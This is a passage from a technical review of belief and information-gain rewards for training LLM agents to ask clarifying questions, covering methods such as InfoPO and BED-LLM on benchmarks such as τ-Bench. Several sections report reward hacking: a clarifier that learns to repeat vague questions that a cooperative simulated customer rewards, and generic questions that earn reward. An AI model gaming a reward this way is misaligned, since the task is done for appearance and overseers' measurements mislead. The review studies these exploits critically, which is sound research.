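Later work has extended the IGPO reward to other agents and other uses. *CIGPO* (2026) applies it to agents that read evidence over several turns. The total belief reward averaged 4.06 in runs that ended with a correct answer and 2.10 in runs that ended with a wrong one, though the paper cautions that easy questions could produce both high rewards and correct answers. Runs that broke the required answer format still averaged 2.97, so an agent can earn substantial belief reward without giving a usable answer. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the policy's probability of the known answer at an earlier stage, to decide which unfinished searches to continue during training.

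All of these methods measure progress with a model that changes during training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, argue that this makes the reward drift. Their assistant answers questions that may omit a detail, such as which year of a financial table the user means, and can ask for clarification first. They measure the belief with a copy of the model that training does not update. They also compare the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, keeping the assistant's question in both cases.

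This second change fixes a flaw in ΔBelief-RL, which adds both the question and the reply to the transcript between readings. A question that lists several kinds of apple might raise the probability of "honeycrisp" just by mentioning apples, whatever the judge replies. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the question's wording has the same direct effect on both readings, so only the user's reply can produce reward.

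An experiment on the effect of freezing compared three assistants, one trained with the frozen copy, one with the current policy, and one without a belief reward. All three received a bonus for asking when the query was ambiguous, and a penalty for not asking then or for asking when the query was clear.

| Belief reward measured by | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when the query was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
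| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 87% |
| Current policy | 0.607 | 23% |
| No belief reward | 0.744 | 76% |

The assistant that measured its own progress did worse than the one with no belief reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could be part of the reason. The result is still hard to reconcile with the gains that Auzina and colleagues and Wang and colleagues got from the policy's own probabilities. Auzina and colleagues also found that a lagged copy of the policy trained worse than their final method, but they didn't clip the reward in that version, and large penalties may have caused the worse result. Li and colleagues limit the log change to between −0.5 and 2, which keeps small penalties and caps large ones. Running Twenty Questions with that limit, once with a frozen copy and once with the current policy, would be a fairer test.

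There is also an argument for measuring belief with the current policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the same model to ask questions and to measure the belief, so that the reward reflects what the policy itself has learned from the answer. A frozen copy could keep rewarding information that the policy no longer needs, but it would not give a higher reward just because the policy's beliefs had started to shift more in response to answers.

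A belief is useful only if the agent acts on it, whichever model measures it. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied visual puzzles in which an agent gathers evidence, for example by lifting cups to find a hidden object, and decides when to answer. They had models write down which answers were still possible before each action. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and a model had listed several possibilities, it still answered 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle.

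Their remedy uses the exact Bayesian belief, which the simulator can compute from the puzzle's rules. It rewards the agent for choosing the best action under that belief, regardless of where the object really is. With two cups left, the agent loses about 7 points for guessing, whether or not the guess is right, and almost nothing for lifting another cup. ΔBelief-RL, by contrast, gives a higher reward for a lucky guess. After training, the agents answered against their own stated belief on at most 2.2% of such turns, and accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

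The agents improved because they kept looking until they had enough evidence. Their stated beliefs did not become consistently more accurate, and their individual steps revealed about as much as before. An assistant that questions people could also benefit from continuing until it has enough evidence, but a developer can't copy the reward directly because it requires the exact probability of every reply. Those probabilities are available for cups, but not for people who talk freely.

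## A clarifying assistant rewarded for revealing the user's goal

One model can also question the user while another does the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at ICML in 2026, Deng and colleagues leave the task agent unchanged and train a small second model, the clarifier, to interrupt with questions for the user. Apart from the usual penalty for drift, the clarifier's only reward is a belief reward. Its training doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task, so any gain in task success has to come from the information it gets from the user.

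### A clarifier beside a tool-using agent

The τ-Bench benchmark simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent handles the customer's request by calling tools, such as a database search or a function that changes a booking. The customer has a detailed goal but reveals it gradually. After each tool result, the clarifier reads everything so far and outputs either "NO" or one question. The customer answers any question, and the agent continues with the answer in its transcript.

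In one conversation, a customer says that travel insurance is already on a booking but isn't showing. The clarifier asks whether the reservation includes insurance. The agent checks, finds that it doesn't, and passes the case to a human because the rules forbid adding insurance after booking. In another, a customer will pay up to $600 for a cabin upgrade, but it's unclear whether that limit applies to the upgrade alone or the total cost. The clarifier can speak only after a tool has run, so the agent makes the upgrade before the clarifier asks. The price is within budget, but the agent has broken the rule that customers must confirm a change first.

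Here the user type is a goal written as text. One customer, for example, wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. Nobody can list all such goals as Wan and colleagues listed eight exercise plans. Deng and colleagues therefore measure belief much as Auzina and colleagues do, by the probability that the model being trained gives to the text. The reward for a question Q and its answer A is

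R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where x is the conversation so far, G is the true goal and L is its length in tokens. They work through two questions to the sneaker customer:

| Question | Average log probability before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still want the gray leather pair? | −3.26 | −3.32 | −0.05 |
| How do you wish to pay? | −3.26 | −2.62 | 0.65 |

A reward of 0.65 means that a typical token of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the gift card number in the reply, but the customer also restated the whole exchange in nearly the same words as the goal, which probably raised the reward too. A card number also adds much more to the reward than a choice between two ways to pay. Before dividing by L, supplying the seven digits to a model that has no idea of them adds 7 × log 10, or about 16 nats, while the payment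 choice adds at most 0.69 nats.

### One reply per question

The ideal reward for a question would be its expected information gain, which averages over every goal and reply the customer might have. With free text, that average is far too expensive to compute. Deng and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that, before dividing by L, the reward for one reply equals

log [P(A | G, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x)]

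This compares how likely the reply is from a customer with this goal and from customers in general. Like any log rise, it averages to the expected information gain if the belief is calibrated. But the calculation that Deng and colleagues use in training, like ΔBelief-RL, also rewards any change caused by the question's wording.

Dividing by L hardly affects training. The clarifier learns through DAPO, a variant of GRPO that compares eight outputs for the same point in a conversation. L is the same for all eight, so it cancels when training divides by the group's standard deviation.

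Each sampled question gets only one reply, so its reward is a noisy estimate. In the headache example, the question to the pregnant user has an expected reward of 0.19, but any single reply earns either 0.47 or −0.92. The standard deviation is 0.55, so it would take about 33 replies to put the average two standard errors above zero. Training reduces this noise by averaging over many conversations, with 128 outputs at each step. Customers in τ-Bench mostly tell the truth, so more of the noise probably comes from how much they say. For example, the customer might have answered the same question about payment with only the card number.

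### Silence earns zero

If the clarifier outputs "NO", the belief doesn't change and the reward is zero. The clarifier can learn to stay silent because a redundant exchange tends to lower the model's probability for the goal, as the confirmation question did, and so earns a negative reward. This depends on an imperfection in the clarifier's belief. If the belief were calibrated, the expected information gain from asking would never be negative, and since the reward includes no penalty for taking the customer's time, silence could at best tie with asking.

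Comparing outputs within a group turns these small losses into a strong signal. If four outputs are confirmations with a reward of −0.05 and four are silences, their advantages are −1 and +1. Replacing one confirmation with the payment question changes the advantages to +2.63 for that question, −0.50 for the remaining confirmations and −0.28 for the silences, so training favours the useful question.

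An assistant can also learn to ask too few questions. When Li and colleagues removed their separate bonus for asking at the right time but kept the belief reward, their assistant asked clarifying questions about 17% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%. A conversation without a question earns no belief reward, so it gives no sign that a question would have helped. In Deng and colleagues' tests, training cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. They had no labels for when a question was needed, so some of the lost questions may have been useful.

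### A customer who doesn't volunteer the answer

The clarifier first trained with τ-Bench's ordinary, cooperative simulated customer. When the clarifier asked whether there was anything to add, the customer revealed the next part of the goal, so the clarifier soon learned to repeat such vague questions. A grounded reward can't prevent this exploit, because the customer's answers are true and do raise the belief in the true goal. The clarifier is rewarded without learning to work out which detail is missing.

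Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter customer, played by Qwen3-14B. This customer answers specific questions but responds to vague ones with "No, that's all" or a request to be more specific. The customer's instructions also include a reply for when the clarifier outputs the placeholder from its own prompt, presumably because this sometimes happened.

They went back to the ordinary customer for testing, so a clarifier that asked only vague questions might have done well in the test too. They didn't include such a clarifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much the strict customer helped.

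### Five versions of the same assistant

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 500 retail conversations. They tested it on 115 other retail tasks and on 50 airline tasks, a domain not included in its training. The agent was Qwen3-8B. They trained one alternative clarifier on a language model's scores for the quality of its questions. They rewarded another with only the log probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the log probability before it.

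| Clarifier | Average success | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 19 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 19 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Judge's score | 13.2% | 21 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| No before-and-after contrast | 12.8% | 18 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Full reward | 17.8% | 21 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The task counts are calculated from the success rates, which are averages over three runs. The average success rate gives the two domains equal weight, although one has more than twice as many tasks.

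The clarifier trained with the full reward solved two more retail tasks and one and a half more airline tasks than the assistant solved with no clarifier. This is very little evidence that it helps. Even if it had rescued four tasks and spoiled none, that result would occur by chance one time in 16 if the clarifier were equally likely to rescue or spoil a task. The judge-trained clarifier solved as many retail tasks as the full-reward clarifier and trailed it by fewer than five airline tasks.

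The drop to 12.8% without the contrast is hard to explain. All eight outputs in a group follow the same conversation, so the missing term is the same for each, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. In the sneaker example, the payment question beats the confirmation by 0.70 with or without the term. The two rewards should therefore train nearly the same clarifier, unless they score silence differently. If chance differences between training runs caused the gap, then chance can move the average by 5 points, which is twice the gain of the full reward over no clarifier.

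Deng and colleagues also had the customer state the whole goal in the first message. The agent then solved 18.0% of tasks on average without a clarifier, so missing information explains few of its failures. On the airline tasks alone, it scored 16% with the full goal and 17.3% with the trained clarifier. The difference is two-thirds of one task, though they take it as a sign that the agent does better when it receives information in small pieces.

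The airline tasks are also a poor measure of whether an agent understands its customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of them, because refusing a request can leave the database in the correct state. Qwen3-8B passed 14.3%, so it would have scored higher by doing nothing. A question can raise its score merely by stopping it from making a wrong change.

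The retail tasks have less of this problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing passes only 5 of the 115. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised tasks in both domains.

### Results with five agents

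The clarifier is a separate model, so it can work with other agents without further training. Deng and colleagues paired it with five agents and compared it with an untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters.

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained 8B clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier | Tasks gained by the trained clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 3 |
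| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% | 7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 2 |

The paper reports that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points. However, the rows of its table average 27.0%, which makes the gain 3.4 points. Together, the five agents solved about 8 more of the 575 retail tasks and 13 or 14 more of the 250 airline tasks. Weighting every task equally gives a gain of 2.6 points.

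Success rose for every agent in both domains, which is better evidence than the comparison with one agent. If the clarifier made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten rising would be about one in 1,000. The true chance is higher because the agents faced the same tasks, and tasks that happened to be easy for this clarifier would help all of them. A small benefit is still more likely than none. Training also raised average success with two other clarifiers, from 14.8% to 17.2% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 15.7% to 19.4% with Qwen3-4B.

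It is less clear that a strong agent needs a *trained* clarifier. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most from the trained one, but it solved about as many tasks with the untrained 8B clarifier (65 in total, against 64 with the trained one). The advantage of training here was that the clarifier interrupted less, asking 0.7 questions per task instead of 2.7.

Most of these agents are also weak by the standards of late 2026. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that three agent programs built on small open models solved 56% to 76% of the retail and airline tasks in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench. The tasks and the simulated customer differ, so the comparison is rough. But a clarifier can't help much if the agent usually fails even when it knows the whole goal.

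### When more questions stop helping

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions per task, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. With a limit of two, conversations were slightly shorter, but the agent solved no more tasks. As the limit increased from 6 to 16, success rose and total steps fell from 26.5 to 23.6, perhaps because the answers saved the agent from useless tool calls. Above 16, conversations grew longer again, but the agent solved no more tasks. They suggest that surplus questions fill the transcript with text that distracts the agent.

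The peak in this experiment, which used "forced sampling", is higher than the 17.8% reached by the clarifier that chose when to ask. This suggests that 1.3 questions per task may be too few for this agent, although the difference is again only five or six tasks.

Asking more often doesn't help if the agent asks at the wrong moment or can't use the answer. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences at random from simulated customers' replies. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a deletion, but success rose by only 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 for one trained with complete replies. When they replayed conversations from the point where a detail was lost, one request at the right moment recovered far more than a request after every deletion.

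An informative answer may also not help with the decision, as when paracetamol suits both the pregnant user and the runner. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with their own implementation of Deng and colleagues' belief reward and compared it with GRPO rewarded only for task outcomes. Each method had the higher average in five of ten settings, mostly by small margins. The largest difference was on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the domain in which Deng and colleagues had trained their clarifier. The model scored 18.0% on these tasks with the belief reward, 27.5% with outcome training and 20.9% untrained.

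Huang and colleagues instead continue the same conversation several times, with and without a given question, and credit the question with the difference in task success. This method had the highest average in all ten settings, including 32.5% on the retail tasks. It directly measures whether an answer helps, but the developer must be able to replay a conversation from the same point with the same customer.

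## Rewarding questions whose answers change the agent's next action

Most rewards described so far judge an answer against something the simulator supplies, such as the right exercise plan, the secret word or the customer's goal. Developers rarely have any of these for real users. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, instead rewards a question if the user's reply made the agent's next action more likely than it would have been without the reply. This doesn't require a list of types, the user's true type or a separate user model.

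### Comparing the same action with and without the reply

The calculation takes place after the training conversation has finished. For each question, the policy computes the probability of the action that the agent actually took next, first with the user's reply in the transcript and then with the reply replaced by "No information found." If the next action consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the reward for the question is

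rₜ = (1/L) Σₖ [log π(yₖ | history, reply, earlier tokens) − log π(yₖ | history, placeholder, earlier tokens)]

An action may be another question, a tool call or a final answer. Both calculations use the same tokens, so the difference comes only from the reply. Neither the policy nor the simulated user has to generate any more text.

The probabilities in the table are invented. For simplicity, each recommendation counts as a single token, and the agent recommends ibuprofen by default.

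| The agent asks | Reply | Next recommendation | Probability with reply | With placeholder | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user is pregnant | Yes | Paracetamol | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| Whether the user is pregnant | No | Ibuprofen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whether the pain is on one side | Yes | Ibuprofen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whether to go on | Yes | Ibuprofen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 |

The question about pregnancy earns a large reward when the answer changes the advice and nothing when it confirms the default. Asking permission to go on also earns a reward, even though every user would say yes, because the agent would probably have asked again rather than given advice if the placeholder had replaced the user's answer. If half the users are pregnant, the two questions earn the same average reward of 1.10.

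A real recommendation has many tokens. If it has 20 and the reply affects only the name of the drug, dividing by the length L reduces the reward from 2.20 to 0.11. Dividing by length hardly affected Deng and colleagues' training, but here L differs between rollouts, so the division favours agents that follow a question with a short action.

If paracetamol suits both users, the reply doesn't change which drug the agent recommends, so the drug's name earns no reward, whereas a belief reward would still favour asking the question. But an agent that begins its advice with "Since you're pregnant" would earn some reward for those words, because the formula measures changes in wording as well as in the decision.

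### Learning when all rollouts score alike

InfoPO combines this information reward with an outcome reward in GRPO. The outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal when every rollout in a group gets the same outcome score.

Kong and colleagues counted how often groups of five rollouts tied early in training. They used three benchmarks: UserGym, a set of eight tasks that include travel planning and guessing a hidden entity; ColBench, in which the agent writes code for a user who leaves out details; and τ²-Bench.

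| Model | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 31.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 34.5% | 81.2% |

A gate gives the information reward more weight in these groups. The advantage for each token is

Â = (outcome advantage) + β · σ(−s/T) · (information advantage)

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome scores in the group, σ is the logistic function, and β and T are fixed settings. Training normalizes the information rewards across all turns in the group and credits each turn only with its own reward.

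When all five rollouts tie, s is zero and the gate is at its maximum of 0.5. This happens even when all five succeed, although the agent may then have nothing left to ask. With outcomes of 0 or 1, if two of the five succeed, the gate falls to about 0.25 in UserGym and ColBench, where T is 0.5, and almost to zero in τ²-Bench, where T is 0.05. So the information reward keeps about half its peak weight in the first two benchmarks, but practically disappears in τ²-Bench as soon as outcomes differ.

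### Mutual information and the minimum needed for success

Kong and colleagues state two theorems about the reward. One equates its expected value with the mutual information between the reply and the next action, given the conversation so far:

E[rₜ] = I(reply; next action | history)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between a user's reply and the agent's next action is zero if every user gives the same reply or if the agent does the same thing whatever the reply.

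The proof compares the action's probability after the actual reply with its average probability over all the replies the user might have given. The training code replaces that average with the action's probability after the placeholder "No information found.", which may be far from the average. The expected reward for a whole action, before dividing by length, then equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence between the agent's average behaviour and its behaviour after the placeholder. Because of this KL term, asking whether to go on earns 1.10 in the example even though the mutual information is zero.

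The average reward stayed between 0.193 and 0.220 across four placeholders, including random tokens. The exact placeholder therefore seems to matter little. But all four stand for a missing reply, so the test doesn't show that any of them approximates an average over real replies.

The other theorem gives a minimum total reward for success. Suppose the user has one of M equally likely goals, and the agent identifies it with an error rate of at most δ. The theorem states that

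E[Σₜ rₜ] ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). If the eight exercise plans were equally common, a success rate of 87.5% would require at least 1.46 nats. This is a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. An agent could collect 1.46 nats by chatting about the weather and repeating what the user said, then recommend the wrong plan.

Even the necessary condition fails when an agent waits before using a reply. Suppose an agent always asks about pregnancy, then about allergies, and then gives the right advice, which depends only on the pregnancy answer. The pregnancy answer doesn't change the next action, which is always the allergy question, and the allergy answer doesn't change the advice. The total reward under the theorem's definition is therefore zero, although the agent is always right and the theorem requires at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. The proof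 misses this case because it drops a term for information from earlier replies.

The same gap affects training. An agent earns more information reward by using each answer immediately, or just by repeating it back, than by collecting several answers before it decides. A reply that doesn't settle the final decision can still earn reward if it changes what the agent asks next. In Boutilier's ring, for example, learning that the user likes one outcome gives the agent a reason to ask about that outcome's neighbours.

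### Results with Qwen2.5-7B

Kong and colleagues compared InfoPO with UserRL, Search-R1 and RAGEN, three other reinforcement learning methods for multi-turn agents. The table gives the average over all benchmarks, then the results for the UserGym tasks on travel preferences and on clarifying a user's intention.

| Training | Average | Travel preferences | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.441 | 1.254 |
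| UserRL | 0.395 | 0.546 | 1.826 |
| Search-R1 | 0.397 | 0.565 | 1.805 |
| RAGEN | 0.410 | 0.538 | 1.815 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.588 | 1.892 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.542 | 1.810 |
| Information reward alone | 0.312 | 0.485 | 1.450 |

The intention score is the total reward over a conversation, not a success rate, and it makes up about a third of InfoPO's average. InfoPO still leads without it, averaging 0.335 to RAGEN's 0.293. The agent wasn't trained on the intention task, so its score there suggests that some of what it learned about clarifying requests carries over to new ones.

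InfoPO's largest gains were on ColBench, where its agent passed every test on 42.6% of programming tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best of the other trained methods. On τ²-Bench, InfoPO led RAGEN by about one percentage point in each domain. On travel preferences, it scored slightly below an untrained GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.596.

The full text of *InfoPO* reports a 14% to 16% improvement over GRPO-based methods, but the table shows an 11% improvement over RAGEN. The abstract on the conference site gives no figure.

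Some of the published numbers can't be correct measurements. With the information reward alone, the agent is listed as passing 28.5% of ColBench's tests on average but every test on 34.2% of tasks, which is impossible. On each of the travel task's eight subsets, UserRL scores exactly 0.008 more than RAGEN and exactly 0.004 more than InfoPO without the gate. Separate measurements would almost never differ so uniformly, so these scores look calculated from the overall averages. They cover two of the competing methods and an important ablation, which makes the main comparison less trustworthy too.

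Without the gate, InfoPO performed no better than the other methods. This could be because the timing of the information reward matters, or because the ungated agent received too much of it. The gate never exceeds 0.5, so if the ungated version used β at full strength, the information reward had two to four times its usual weight in UserGym. Performance was stable for β between 0.1 and 0.5 and much worse at 2. Testing a fixed weight equal to the gate's average would show whether adjusting the weight from group to group helps.

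The second set of probability calculations also made training take about 1.63 times as long on average. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same training time, which might narrow the gap.

### Do vague questions earn the reward?

InfoPO's reward could encourage vague questions, as Deng and colleagues' reward did, because a long answer to "Could you tell me more?" can easily change what the agent does next. To check for this, Kong and colleagues classified the questions in the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. They counted a question as targeted if the agent was asking for a specific detail that the task needed, such as an order number.

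| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-rewarded turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The shares partly reflect how often the agent asked each kind of question, so the average rewards are better evidence. With the gate, targeted questions earned nearly twice as much reward as generic ones, and the difference remained when the researchers compared replies of similar length. But generic questions still earned substantial rewards. In a separate analysis of τ²-Bench, meaningless actions, such as repeated or invalid tool calls, earned only 0.017 on average.

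Both agents used the same formula for the information reward, yet without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones. The formula alone therefore doesn't prevent the exploit. An outcome reward strong enough to keep the agent working on the user's task seems to prevent it. The poor results with the information reward alone also suggest this.

### Whether a changed action shows a better belief

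An answer can change the agent's action for the worse. In the earlier example, one pregnant user in five says they haven't seen a doctor in the past month. If that answer makes the agent more likely to recommend ibuprofen, and the agent then recommends it, the question earns a positive information reward. A grounded reward for the rise in log probability would be −0.92.

For any given reply, the expected reward for a whole action is the divergence between the agent's action probabilities with and without that reply, which is never negative. InfoPO's reward thus resembles the divergence between beliefs, which produced the worst tutor in Wan and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because the outcome reward in InfoPO's tasks, unlike in tutoring, depends on what the user wants.

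Actions can also change for reasons that have little to do with the user's goal. If a user replies in Spanish, the agent will probably switch to Spanish, and nearly every token of its next message becomes more likely than with the placeholder. Conversely, a belief can improve without affecting the next action, as in the allergy example. The visual-puzzle agents studied by Sin and colleagues also acted against their stated beliefs.

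Li and colleagues also apply their objection about drifting rewards to InfoPO. As an agent becomes more decisive, it will react more strongly to the same answer, so its reward will rise even if its questions don't improve. Normalizing within each group removes a rise that affects all questions equally, but not one that favours some questions over others. Li and colleagues tested a frozen copy only with a reward that uses the correct answer, so it isn't known whether freezing would help InfoPO.

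The task of guessing a hidden entity would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure the probability that the policy gives to the true entity after each reply, then check whether the questions with the highest information reward raised that probability most.

### Other rewards that need no known answer

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, apply nearly the same reward to web search, with retrieved passages in place of the user's reply. They don't insert a placeholder. Instead, they stop the model from attending to the passages while it computes the probability of the next action. Each search also gets credit for the rewards of later turns. They tested the two rewards separately and together on seven sets of questions, again with Qwen2.5-7B:

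| Reward | Answer score (0 to 100) | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Information only | 43.0 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 50.4 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

With the information reward alone, the agent learned to use whatever it found, relevant or not. Adding the outcome reward made it more selective. Unlike in InfoPO, the information reward alone beat the outcome reward alone, perhaps because a search usually returns something related to the question. The combined method also outscored Wang and colleagues' IGPO, which reached 45.7 when Guo and colleagues ran it. IGPO had scored 60.2 in its original experiments, so this ranking may depend on the setup. The extra calculation added only 5% to 9% to training time.

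*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way to reward a belief directly, without knowing whether it is true. A model plays bargaining and poker games against itself, and each player has a hidden persona that affects how it negotiates or bets. Before acting, the model guesses the other player's persona. The reward for the guess is the log probability of what the model observes next, calculated as if the guess were right, so a guess scores well if it predicts the other player's behaviour. Bayes' rule uses the same quantity to update a belief.

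During training, the guesses became more accurate in both games, although the model never saw the true personas. To find out whether the guesses affected play, the researchers replaced them with random or true personas in the trained model. In one bargaining role, the model earned 0.160 with its own guesses, 0.009 with random personas and 0.197 with the true ones. In the other role, the figures were 0.429, 0.406 and 0.506, so its own guesses helped much less there. Replacing the guesses tests whether an agent uses its belief, which InfoPO's experiments don't test.

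Applying the method to real users would be harder. Both players in *EpiAgent* are the same model, so each can predict its opponent better than it could predict a stranger. The reward also trains the guess rather than the choice of question, so an assistant would still need another reason to ask.

Simpler rewards use only the model's confidence. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework, includes several such rewards and warns that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors, as the tutor rewarded for falling entropy did. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalizes observations that add nothing to the agent's knowledge.

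Rewards of this kind can lead even a perfect learner to choose the less informative option. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm may ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or turn on a display that shows partly random digits and colours for as long as the agent plays. They prove that an agent rewarded for surprising observations, or for its influence over what it observes, always chooses the display. InfoPO isn't among the rewards they study, but an agent that repeated the display's output in its next action would also earn InfoPO's reward.

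The result for belief rewards is more favourable. If there are finitely many possibilities and each starts with nonzero probability, a more informative policy always scores higher on the undiscounted sum of information gain. This guarantee requires exact Bayesian beliefs, which a language model doesn't have.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes crediting an observation at whichever later decision uses it. Their example is a robot that must look at a set of cables before unplugging them, because it will have to reconnect them hundreds of steps later. The method hides the observation from the recorded history and estimates how much worse the agent's best choice would then be. The pregnancy answer would earn credit even if the agent then asked about allergies before giving advice, but not if paracetamol suited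 everyone. Two answers that are useful only in combination, as in Boutilier's ring, would both earn credit. The method needs an outcome reward but not the user's type. Strauss and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the credit never makes an action look better than it is, but they have not yet implemented the estimator.

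## Learning preferences without a belief reward

A belief reward is worth using only if simpler methods can't achieve the same result. A developer can instead have the model calculate during the conversation which question would be most informative, or train it on examples of good questions. With data about earlier users, a few answers from a new user may be enough to predict the rest.

### Choosing each question by calculation

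Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model as it is, without training. Before each question, the model goes through four steps:

1. It lists hypotheses about the hidden fact, such as famous people in Twenty Questions or descriptions of a user's taste in films. It drops any hypothesis under which an answer already received would have a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.
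2. It proposes up to 15 questions, each with a few fixed answers.
3. It estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, which gives the expected information gain of every question.
4. It asks the question with the highest gain and adds the reply to the transcript.

For a question x with answer y and hypotheses θ₁ to θ_N, the estimate in step 3 is

gain(x) ≈ H[(1/N) Σₙ p(y | θₙ, x)] − (1/N) Σₙ H[p(y | θₙ, x)]

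The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden fact were known. In the headache example, the question about seeing a doctor has a first term of 0.693 and a second of 0.500. The difference is 0.193, the same gain as before, but the calculation needs only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. This helps a lot when the hypotheses are whole paragraphs.

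Several earlier methods left out the second term. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain if the celebrity's name were known (0.88 bits), so the question gains only 0.01 bits of information about who the celebrity is. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits.

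The table gives success rates in Twenty Questions with Qwen2.5-72B, for 100 hidden items in each category, and the time needed for all 100 animals.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 32% | 32% | 26 |
| Model picks from the candidate questions itself | 61% | 39% | 40% | 45 |
| BED-LLM without dropping hypotheses | 46% | 26% | 24% | 191 |
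| BED-LLM without the second term | 85% | 59% | 51% | 166 |
| BED-LLM | 95% | 84% | 62% | 149 |

Dropping contradicted hypotheses mattered even more than the second term. Without this check, the model's beliefs contradicted some of what it had been told. In one game, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as possibilities after being told that the person was male. A belief reward computed by a language model could have the same fault.

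For film preferences, Choudhury and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model turn the ratings of 200 real MovieLens users into short descriptions, then gave each description to a simulated user. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions. After each reply it recommended ten films, which the simulated user scored from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting with every combination of models, although prompting was more competitive than in Twenty Questions. The advantage disappeared without the second term, which matters because people disagree about many things, such as ice cream, that are unrelated to their taste in films.

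The film test used as few as five hypotheses at a time. Rainforth (2026), one of the method's developers, gives an example in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* of someone who loves fast-paced thrillers with clever twists and dislikes predictable plots and subtitles. Much of that would fit a large share of filmgoers, and five such descriptions can't represent the full range of tastes. Choudhury and colleagues tested how many hypotheses the method needs and found that the ranking of five questions had settled by ten hypotheses. But they tested this at one turn of a celebrity game, where hypotheses are much more distinct than in the film test.

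BED-LLM took 89 seconds per game, about 5.6 times as long as the 16 seconds for plain prompting. With a belief reward, the extra computation happens during training, and the trained model can then write each question directly. This favours training for an assistant with many users, and BED-LLM for a new task that no model has been trained on.

### Choosing actions that change the user

PUMA, the system in *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also chooses actions during the conversation, but learning about the user is only part of its task. It counsels simulated clients about changing a habit. The hidden fact is the client's readiness, which has three stages, from not considering change to preparing for it. Readiness can change during the conversation, and PUMA's job is to increase it.

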